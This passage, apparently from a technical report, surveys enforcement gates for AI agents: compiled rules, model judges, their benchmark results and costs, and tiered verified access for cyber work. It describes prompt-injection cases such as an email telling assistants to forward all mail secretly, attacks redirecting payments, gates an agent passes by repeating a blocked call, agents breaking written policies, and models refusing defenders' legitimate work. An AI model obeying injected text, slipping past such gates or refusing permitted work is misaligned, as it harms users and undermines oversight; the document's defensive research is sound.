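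AWS replies that fixed rules create a "safety envelope" within which the agent can act freely, whereas a hard-coded workflow prescribes every step. That is a good answer for the shop, because its rule restricts only the payment. The agent can still decide what to look up, how to explain the returns policy and whether to suggest an exchange. The answer is less convincing for a general assistant, whose developers can't list in advance what users will ask for. Fixed rules therefore suit products with a narrow intended use much better than products sold for any work task.

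The other common objection, that fixed rules can't judge meaning, is largely right. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can check against the call and the stored records, which excludes policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but it can't determine whether the text promises compensation that the shop never approved. It can require the word "damaged" in a refund's reason field, but that doesn't show the item was damaged, because the agent fills in the field from what the customer typed.

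Developers can make a rule depend partly on what content means by using a model's output as one of the rule's inputs. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes rules that use a classifier's score, such as one for harmful content or suspected prompt injection, and ActGov's records work in a similar way. The rule stays fixed, but its decisions are only as reliable as the classifier or label it uses.

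Sometimes a person can supply the fact instead. If a warehouse employee inspects the returned kettle and records it as damaged, a rule that checks the returns database can allow the $89 refund without interpreting anything the customer wrote.

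## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can run

The shop's $75 limit takes one line of Cedar. An airline's policy covers bookings, cancellations, baggage and compensation, with exceptions to many of its rules, and somebody has to turn all of it into code before a policy engine can apply it. Reddy and colleagues wrote their four airline checks by hand. Several newer systems use a language model to translate policies into code.

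Translating a written policy into machine rules is difficult because companies write policies for people, who fill in what the text leaves out. An employee who reads "authenticate the customer before doing anything else" knows that looking up the customer's email address is part of authenticating them. A policy engine applies only the rule it has, so it blocks the lookup if the rule covers it.

### The four passes of NOMOS

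Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler of the same name, which converts a policy document into rules for a gate that checks an agent's tool calls. Each rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The predicate is a condition that software can test, such as whether a booking is in basic economy, and the clause is the policy sentence behind the rule. There are two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks them until it holds. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a forbidden rule lets it through. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

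The compiler works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It must pick conditions from a fixed list and can only express "block when this condition holds". Because its answers vary, NOMOS runs this pass five times and later drops candidates that only a minority of runs produced.
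3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. **Materialise.** Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, plus a report of every repair and rejection.

When the model could write rules freely, it wrote some backwards, blocking the case that the policy permits. The restriction in the second pass solved this problem.

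A person still has to prepare the fixed list of conditions. Yu and colleagues prepared 34 for three kinds of business. For each condition, they also prepared code to evaluate it and tables showing which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. A policy clause that needs a condition outside the list can't become a rule.

While the agent works, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent writing "the customer has approved this" has no effect on the gate's decision.

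### Rules that cannot work

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to start by identifying the customer, either by email or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two that look customers up by email and by name, so the agent could not have authenticated anyone. NOMOS removed the two lookup tools from the rule and kept the rest.

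The airline policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to the booking database. The model applied this requirement to eight tools that only read or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check. NOMOS restricted the rule to tools that change something.

Yu and colleagues counted these and other structural defects, meaning rules that name real tools but can't work properly:

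| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the code can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

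The final set had only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. These low counts make the model's work look worse than it was, because 42 airline candidates and 45 retail candidates were duplicates from the five repeated runs. NOMOS rejected 27 airline candidates and 3 retail candidates outright, including four that appeared in too few runs.

In a separate set of candidates compiled with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A more capable model reduced the problem, but one of its 15 airline rules would have blocked all 14 tools because it required authentication, and the airline agent has no tool for authenticating anyone.

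These checks only compare names in lists, so they take milliseconds and need no mathematical solver. But the deadlock check looks at one rule at a time, so it would pass two rules that each block the tool the other depends on.

### How often agents break a written policy

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on an agent running gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model, with the policy in its prompt. They ran the agent on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, several times each, with and without the gate. They looked only at calls that change something, such as a cancellation or an exchange. They counted a call as a violation if it broke a clause in a separate, hand-written set of rules, because using the gate's own rules would have guaranteed a good result.

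| | Without the gate | With the gate | Looser reading, without | Looser reading, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611 calls) | 6.9% (40 of 582) | 13.6% | 5.3% |

Under the strict reading, every change needs its own confirmation, while under the looser one, a customer who says "yes" to "I'll cancel both bookings" has approved both cancellations. Most people would probably read the exchange the looser way, so those figures are a better guide to how often the agent did something its customer hadn't agreed to. The gate has a large effect under either reading.

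The percentages cover 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, not the full policies. The retail set originally had nine. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of 160 calls, and it disagreed with their checker about half the time. Most of the disagreements were over interpretation or were Claude's mistakes, but three exposed gaps in the retail checker. Filling those gaps raised the gated retail rate from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiled rules were missing the same clauses.

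An agent can also avoid violations by doing less, and the gated airline agent made only a third as many changes. Its success rate still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that could be chance. The share of tasks in which three attempts would all succeed rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is probably not due to chance. The compiled rules also did at least as well as a set of 16 hand-written rules, which gave a success rate of 42.8%.

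With the gate, the retail success rate fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. However, the benchmark mainly scores the final state of the database, so an agent can break the policy along the way and still pass. On the strict reading, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without the gate contained a violation. The share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the gate on that reading, but barely changed on the looser one, from 47.1% to 47.8%.

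Stronger models break these policies less often. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two sets of tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its gate, FORGE, blocked at least one call in 11% of airline runs and 10% of retail runs. On the airline tasks it blocked about one call for every six runs, whereas gemma without a gate averaged nearly one violation per run. The two studies used different rules, and FORGE's are more lenient about confirmation, so the true gap between the models is probably smaller. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

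### Rules from a document or from a request

NOMOS compiles one set of rules from a policy document and applies it to every conversation, whereas Progent drafts a new list for each request. Yu and colleagues compared them on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where most of the attacks try to redirect the user's money. AgentDojo has no written policy, so the researchers wrote a one-page document, which NOMOS compiled into three rules:

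- The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history.
- A new password must come from the user.
- The agent may make a change only if the user asked for one.

Both systems used gemma-4-26B.

| | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
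| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests to pay a bill. "Pay the bill" doesn't name an account, so rules drafted from that request can't restrict the recipient, and the attacker's account number gets through. The NOMOS rule on recipients applies however the user phrases the request, but it also blocks the legitimate payment for one of the two requests, because the correct account number appears only in the bill.

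Both systems therefore reduced the share of legitimate work completed, Progent by 16.7 percentage points and NOMOS by 8.3. With only 16 different tasks, the difference between them could be chance. The comparison also somewhat favoured NOMOS, because its developers wrote the banking policy and revised it after it blocked too much legitimate work in runs without attacks. They could test only Progent's automatic mode because Progent's hand-written rules aren't public, which also favoured NOMOS.

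The zero in the table also leaves out some harm. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injected instruction but sent the money to someone already in the account's history. The policy allows such payments, and AgentDojo doesn't count them as successful attacks.

On AgentDojo's other tasks, NOMOS let through few or no attacks, but the cost to legitimate work varied enormously:

| Tasks | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
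|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

A Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article a colleague posted. The agent has to open a link the user never typed, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. A rule that accepts only targets the user has named can't distinguish the legitimate request from the attack. The rule interfered less with the banking tasks because the recipient is usually someone the user has named or who appears in the account's history.

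### What other systems guarantee

FORGE is more expressive than NOMOS because it records how each event in a run depends on earlier ones. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. In this example, the agent must not email anything outside the company if the message depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

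The rule denies action *a* if all three conditions on the right hold. Other rules pass the labels along, so an event that depends on a tainted event is also tainted. In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini followed an injected instruction and emailed top-secret plans to an attacker in all five runs, despite a prompt forbidding it. With FORGE, the plans never leaked.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules deny will never run, as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the facts correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation of the policy into Datalog rules. A language model can write these rules from the policy document, and the developers then check that every requirement has a rule and that each rule is based on the document. On the airline and retail tasks, FORGE added less than 7% to running time and less than 4% to the cost of model calls.

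Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, offer a mathematical proof about the policy code itself. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, along with a contract that the function must meet:

{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. For the shop, C_post could be that the function returns "allow" only if the refund is at most $75. A program called a verifier tries to prove this for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the amounts somebody thought to try. If the proof fails, the verifier's error goes back to the model, which revises its work.

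VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on the ASB benchmark from between 50% and 64% without a defence to zero, with four different models. The proof may have contributed little to this result, because when the researchers added the stages one by one, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the proof stage. The system also needs a language model at runtime to fill in the function's arguments, and, as with ActGov, the proof doesn't cover that step.

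AWS sells a simpler conversion as part of AgentCore. A language model turns a plain-English rule into Cedar, and software checks that the result refers to real tools and arguments. Cedar's analysis program then looks for rules that allow everything, block everything or contain impossible conditions. In AWS's example, a refund rule could never allow a refund because its author wrote "and" instead of "or", which required a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier.

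Users still have to write precisely. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against "A or B and C" without brackets. AWS has since extended the conversion to Dogwood's rules about sequences, and users can import whole policy documents, according to *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. AWS says its checks improve accuracy significantly but gives no error rates, so a buyer can't compare the conversion's accuracy with that of NOMOS.

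| System | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Each rule is free of the listed structural defects | Whether the rule matches its clause; deadlocks between rules | A person prepares the list of conditions |
| FORGE | A denied action never runs, if FORGE intercepts every action and has the right facts | Whether the Datalog matches the policy | Connecting FORGE to every route by which the agent can act |
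| VeriGuard | The code meets its contract for every input | Whether the contract matches the policy; whether the inputs are right | A verifier, and a model call at each check |
| AWS's conversion to Cedar | Rules fit the tools, and the analysis finds no impossible or all-permitting rule | Whether the Cedar matches what the author meant | Authors must spell out each user, action and condition |

The shop has one limit on one tool, so it would get little from a proof or a record of dependencies. Someone could check the Cedar rule in a minute by reading it. FORGE's extra features are more useful when a decision depends on where information came from, as in the email example.

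### Why a verified rule can still be wrong

All four systems can check a rule's form, or its agreement with another formal text, much better than they can check its meaning. In a trial on telecom tasks, NOMOS compiled a clause that told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. It still passed every structural check because it named a real tool and a condition that software could test.

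Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rule over recordings of the agent working without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that ended successfully. NOMOS flags a rule for repair if it would refuse at least 90% of the calls to one of its tools in successful runs.

A less extreme error stayed below that threshold. The airline policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocks every use of the flight-change tool on such bookings. But the agent also needs that tool to move a passenger to a better cabin on the same flights, which another clause permits. In the recordings, all 15 calls that the rule would have refused were attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy clearly permitted at least three of them. The hand-written rules used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so these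 upgrades were counted as violations. Correcting for this would lower the ungated airline violation rate from 66.3% to 63.5%.

FORGE's developers translated the same airline policy differently in at least two places:

| Subject | Rule in NOMOS | Rule in FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy bookings | Blocks any use of the flight-change tool | Blocks a change of flight or date but allows a cabin upgrade |
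| Customer's confirmation | Each attempted change uses up one "yes" | One "yes" anywhere earlier in the conversation is enough |

FORGE's version is right about cabin upgrades, but both versions have problems with confirmation. FORGE's rule in effect treats a customer's agreement to change one booking as agreement to cancel another. Under the NOMOS rule, one customer approved a booking, the agent's first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the second. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human. A verifier can't determine which version the airline wants, because the policy doesn't specify how long a customer's confirmation remains valid.

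Rules that are too weak are harder to find by replay because they refuse nothing. For the travel tasks, NOMOS compiled a clause about calendar events into a rule that only checked whether the user had asked for some change. One user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker had requested. In another compilation of the same policy, NOMOS produced a stricter rule that would have blocked the event.

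The compiler can also miss a clause. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the other sections may contain nothing that a tool-call rule could enforce, but someone has to read them to find out. NOMOS stores each rule with its source sentence, which helps a reviewer check the rules it produced. To find missed clauses, the reviewer has to start from the policy and look for the rule that should enforce each clause.

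## Checking actions with a model as judge

A company can use a language model as a judge that checks at runtime whether each proposed action complies with its written policy, so the policy doesn't have to be translated into code. The Google Cloud engine that rejects the $89 refund works this way. Google calls the product semantic governance policies, and it was still in preview in late November 2026, as Pogorelec reports in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026).

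### Google's semantic governance policies

The shop can attach a constraint, such as its refund limit, to one tool or to all of an agent's tools. For each proposed call, the judge receives five inputs:

- the user's current message;
- the shop's written constraints;
- the list of available tools;
- the earlier conversation;
- the proposed call.

The call has to match the user's request and obey the constraints. The judge checks the match even if the shop has written no constraints, but the shop can turn this check off.

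If the call fails either test, the engine replaces the model's response, including the call, with a denial. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that the shop can replace the judge's reason with its own wording.

Google Cloud gives the refund as one example and an email with a hidden instruction as another:

| | Refund | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | A refund for an $89 order | Jordan: "Read my new emails each morning and process what you can" |
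| Constraint | No automatic refunds over $75 | None |
| What the agent reads | The order record | An email from Sasha that tells assistants to forward all incoming mail to an outside address and not to alert the user |
| Proposed call | `request_refund`, amount 89 | `send_email`, to the outside address |
| Matches the request? | Yes | No |
| Obeys the constraints? | No | Yes, as there are none |
| Verdict | Deny | Deny |

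The second verdict is less certain than the first because Jordan's request is vague. "Process what you can" might reasonably include forwarding an invoice to the accounts department, so the judge has to infer what Jordan probably meant. A constraint that allows email only to company addresses would make the case easy, but a fixed rule could enforce that constraint without a judge.

Pogorelec describes a case that needs a model as judge. A finance team's policy allows unreleased quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses until the earnings release. A fixed rule can compare addresses and dates, but it can't tell whether an email's text reveals the results.

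The judge cannot independently verify what it reads. It decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so Google advises companies to put facts such as the earnings date in the instructions. In another of Google Cloud's examples, a policy forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved a $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign on that statement alone. If the shop's policy allowed larger refunds "with a manager's approval", a customer could similarly claim to have that approval.

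Google's engine also can't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. A streamed call may return an error or no verdict, so a shop has to turn streaming off for the agent's model.

Google's documentation gives no error rates. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* that Google plans to test the product on AgentDojo. Until then, a business can try it in a log-only mode like AgentCore's.

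### PolicyGuide: following the whole workflow

A judge that acts only on tool calls can miss violations that happen earlier. When a customer's mobile data fails, a telecom agent may have to ask whether airplane mode is on, tell the customer to switch it off, and then check the connection. The customer makes the change on their own phone, so if the agent skips a step, there may be no tool call for the judge to stop.

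Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, built a judge that follows the procedure from the start. Before deployment, a language model converts the written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition that shows when it is complete. Every time the customer writes, the judge:

1. lists the customer's open requests;
2. resumes each one at its last recorded step;
3. moves forward until it reaches a step that the conversation and tool results don't show to be complete;
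4. tells the agent what that step requires.

The customer's messages count as evidence of what the customer wants, but only tool results count as evidence of eligibility. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph.

The researchers tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge. They compared it with PolicyGuard, their earlier judge, which reads the conversation only when the agent proposes a change to a record. The table gives the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

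| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

Only the telecom result clearly favours following the whole workflow. PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on the airline and retail sets could be chance. This difference is consistent with how much each policy depends on the order of steps. The researchers counted 27 of 50 requirements that do so for telecom, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for retail.

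Giving the agent the graph without the separate judge reduced success from 57.5% to 35.0% on a smaller set of 40 retail tasks.

PolicyGuide is expensive and slow. It made 7 to 12 judge calls per task, which added $0.34 to $0.56 to the agent's own costs. Conversations took about five and a half times as long, with the average retail task rising from 35 seconds to 194. Few customers would wait that long to change a delivery address, but a telecom company might accept the delay if it avoids a second call to support.

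PolicyGuide also works more as advice than as enforcement. It blocks the first unauthorised change, then stops blocking until the customer writes again, so an agent that immediately repeats the call gets through. If the judge fails, the agent carries on without it. A shop that used PolicyGuide would still need a separate rule to enforce its $75 limit.

### Decision Gate: acting on a probability

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a cheaper "decision gate" called JevAct. For each tool that changes a record, a language model converts the policy before deployment into a Python function, a list of yes/no questions, and a logical rule that combines the answers. The function checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. The questions cover matters such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation and confirmed its details.

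A decision model called Kev answers the questions. Instead of writing text, it returns a probability for each possible answer, and the gate converts this into a decision:

answer = "no" if P(yes) ≤ 0.05, otherwise "yes"

Suppose the question is whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. If Kev gives a 4% probability that they did, the gate records "no" and sends the call back to the agent with an explanation. At 20%, the gate records "yes", even though by Kev's estimate the customer probably didn't confirm.

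This threshold avoids false alarms but misses many errors. The researchers replayed 260 airline calls that they had labelled good or bad. Kev's answers flagged 2 of the 159 good calls and only 32 of the 101 bad ones. A higher threshold could not have caught all the rest, because 42 of the bad calls failed none of the questions. The questions covered the policy better than they covered the customer's request. Also, after the gate rejects two proposals in a row, it lets the third run unchecked.

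On telecom tasks, a second check looks for agents that give up before trying the required steps. All eight agents tested improved, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the newer Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. However, the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers. On airline tasks, four agents improved and two got worse. The researchers also tested nine agents on 800 function-calling tasks without a written policy, and all nine became more consistent, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

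Much of the airline benefit came from ordinary code. GPT-4.1, as the agent, succeeded on 50% of tasks without the gate, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone, and 72% with both. These figures come from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, so the gap between 68% and 72% is two tasks.

### What a judge adds

Model judges have their clearest advantage over fixed rules when an action's danger depends on its meaning. *AgentTrust*, a June 2026 paper on a system that screens agents' actions, tested both methods mainly on such cases. Fixed rules classified 48.1% of the actions correctly, while four model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

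A judge can also use context that isn't recorded in a structured field. If a customer asks for an exchange and the agent proposes a $60 refund, the shop's Cedar rule allows the refund, but a judge can read the customer's request and flag the mismatch.

The policy is also easier to change, because a compliance officer can edit a sentence in Google's product without touching the agent's code. The sentence still has to be as precise as one written for AWS's conversion to Cedar. Google Cloud's example of a bad constraint bans refunds to "angry shoppers" outside business hours, without defining anger or giving a time zone.

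### What a judge costs

Checking each action with a model adds delay. Yu and colleagues compared the compiled rules in NOMOS with a model judge that reads the conversation. Over 250 runs, the judge needed 347 model calls, one for each proposed change. The rules needed none and took about 3 microseconds per decision, whereas a model judge usually takes seconds.

In Google's sample log, one verdict on a refund uses 1,859 tokens, nearly all of them input. The total price depends heavily on the design. For 10,000 conversations like those in the airline tests, PolicyGuide would cost about $4,000. JevAct's judge would cost about $200 with GPT-4.1 and less than $20 with Kev, assuming the company keeps its own hardware fully busy.

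A faster judge may also be more cautious. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a decision model with an ordinary language model as judge. Review took 1.33 seconds per task with the decision model and 4.80 with the language model, but the agent completed only 51 of 64 normal tasks with the decision model, compared with 57 with the language model. The test couldn't show which judge was safer, because the agent committed no violations even without a judge.

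**Differing verdicts.** A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec warns that a judge's verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. A company may also test one judge and unknowingly run another, in which case it can't rely on its test results. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had replied.

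A model acting as judge could be manipulated by the text it reads. To decide whether Jordan's mail may be forwarded, it may have to read Sasha's email, which could contain a sentence written to persuade it. Requiring evidence from tools helps. In a test with customers who lied about their eligibility, PolicyGuide reduced successful attacks from 20.0% to 8.7%, and PolicyGuard reduced them to 12.5%. Even the lower rate is about one attempt in eleven, which is too many for a limit on payments.

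| Property | Fixed rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| What it can test | Values, records and recorded events | Also meaning, such as what an email reveals |
| The same case twice | Same decision | Possibly a different decision |
| Time per check | Microseconds to milliseconds | Usually seconds |
| Price per check | Almost nothing | From a fraction of a cent to several cents |
| Changing the policy | Edit and test code | Edit and test a sentence |
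| A case nobody foresaw | The default decision | A judgement, which may be wrong |
| Persuasive text | No effect, unless the rule takes a fact from it | Can change the verdict |
| Assurance before use | Tests, and proofs of some properties | Tests only |

### Letting fixed rules decide first

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends fixed enforcement wherever a company can define its policy precisely enough. The judge then handles what remains. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds a rule for disagreements: a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, never the reverse. For the shop, that means:

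allow if amount ≤ 75 AND the judge finds that the customer asked for this refund

An $89 refund fails however persuasive the customer is, and the shop doesn't have to pay for a verdict on it.

*AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier paper on the same screening system from May, measured the effect of having a model judge every action the rules had not blocked. Missed dangerous actions fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, while false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. In a pilot, the researchers called the judge only when the rules returned a warning or flagged the action for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with only about 30% of the increase in false alarms.

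Calling the judge less often also saves time. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most decisions with faster automated checks and calls a judge for the remaining 3.1%. The average delay per run is 0.07 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge decides everything. The drawback is that when the automated checks wrongly approve an action, the judge doesn't review it and can't correct the mistake.

Combining the two methods works best if they make different mistakes. If two checks miss violations independently, the share that both miss is the product of their miss rates. Yang tested this on 560 actions that a gate should block, using AgentTrust's rules and several model judges:

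| Pair | Each misses alone | Both should miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent checks:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of violations that both checks miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The rules and the judge together are equivalent to about 2.1 checks, while the two judges together are equivalent to only 1.3. A company that already has one judge would therefore gain more from adding good fixed rules than from adding a second judge.

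The result depends on rules that suit the actions. AgentTrust's developers had tuned or patched the rules on most of these cases, and the rules missed 52.9% on a separate set. The test also didn't include anyone trying to defeat both checks at once.

Someone also has to decide which conditions to check with code and which to give to the judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

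Rhodes asked four language models to sort conditions in this way. They agreed on clear cases but not on legal text. Of 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, GPT-4o assigned 41 to code and Llama 3.1 assigned 145. In a set of rules for a working agent, reference labels that also came from a model marked 24 conditions as needing judgement, and GPT-4o assigned 17 of them to code. This mistake is more dangerous than the reverse, because the code can approve an action without anyone having assessed the condition that needed judgement.

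Rhodes proposes sending a condition to code only if several models agree and the resulting check passes tests. For example, the check must read fields that the agent can't write, and its result must change when those fields change. That effort makes sense for a bank with thousands of externally imposed rules, but the shop has few enough limits for an employee to sort them by hand.

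## Giving different roles different limits

Attackers and defenders often send the same cybersecurity requests, so a rule or model judge that reads only the request has to treat both groups the same way. If the provider blocks requests for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), professional testers can't get one either, but allowing those requests helps intruders.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models refuse most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August 2026 that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. These refusals deprive defenders of useful help, because the models are good at finding flaws. Project Glasswing gave a selected group of organisations access to Anthropic's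 Mythos models, and those organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in about four months, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

Both companies now offer verified access, meaning looser safeguards for people and organisations that pass checks on identity and purpose. Let m be the share of applicants who intend harm, b the share of those who pass verification, and g the share of legitimate applicants who pass. Then

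share of approved users who intend harm = mb / (mb + (1 − m)g)

Suppose 1 applicant in 100 intends harm, and verification passes 5% of those applicants and 90% of the others. Only about 1 approved user in 1,800 would then intend harm, so the provider can allow requests that it would have to block from the general public. This result depends on the 5% rate, which a provider can't measure well because an impostor who passes looks like any other customer.

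### One flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the effect of giving different roles different limits, using a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. OpenAI has since changed its access levels, but the principle is the same.

When a user with ordinary access asks for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 refuses, or a filter flags the chat. For a user with verified access, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If that user then asks it to use the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines and offers a safer way to check systems the user owns. Given the same request, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less, builds the attack and tries it on a local test server.

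The second request doesn't show who owns the website, so OpenAI has to rely on its earlier vetting of the customer, the customer's promise to test only authorised systems, and monitoring for misuse.

### Applying to Anthropic's program

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its original Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes the merged program's three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

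| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
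| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access only have to add a description of their security work and accept the terms.

Red Team Access requires evidence of real testing work, which depends on the applicant:

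- A company's own testing team must show that the company has an established security program, for example through a recognised certificate. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its testers' qualifications or past work.
- A testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw.
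- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An applicant for Specialized Access must show authority to test critical systems and list the work that Red Team Access would still block. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough on its own to qualify, because most grid operators only need Defense Access.

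Organisations must also attest to security controls that protect their accounts:

| Tier | Required controls |
|---|---|
| Defense | Multi-factor login; replacing API keys (the credentials that programs use) at least every seven days |
| Red Team | Also: login methods that resist phishing, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
| Specialized | Also: single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |

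From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and prohibit long-lived API keys. Anthropic relies on the organisation's word that it has controls such as background checks, but Anthropic's developer console can enforce some others. For example, a workspace in either of the two higher tiers stays inactive until an administrator turns API keys off.

### From approval to use

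On most business products, approval alone changes nothing. An administrator has to choose who gets the looser safeguards:

- On Enterprise plans, the administrator attaches the access to a custom role and assigns groups of employees to that role.
- In the developer console, the administrator attaches it to a workspace, a separate area with its own members. It can't be the default workspace.
- On Team plans, access applies to everyone automatically, so a company can't give it to its security staff without also giving it to the marketing department.

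In the console, every administrator counts towards the user limit. A company with 70 testers and 6 separate administrators would have 76 users, one above the Red Team limit, and all its workspaces would lose access until it removed someone.

Approval covers only internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own systems and independent research into flaws. A firm that tests clients' systems by attacking them with permission therefore needs a second approval for each service it sells. Anthropic accepts a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate Claude and clients receive only results that staff have reviewed. With Defense Access, a company can also apply to sell a product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

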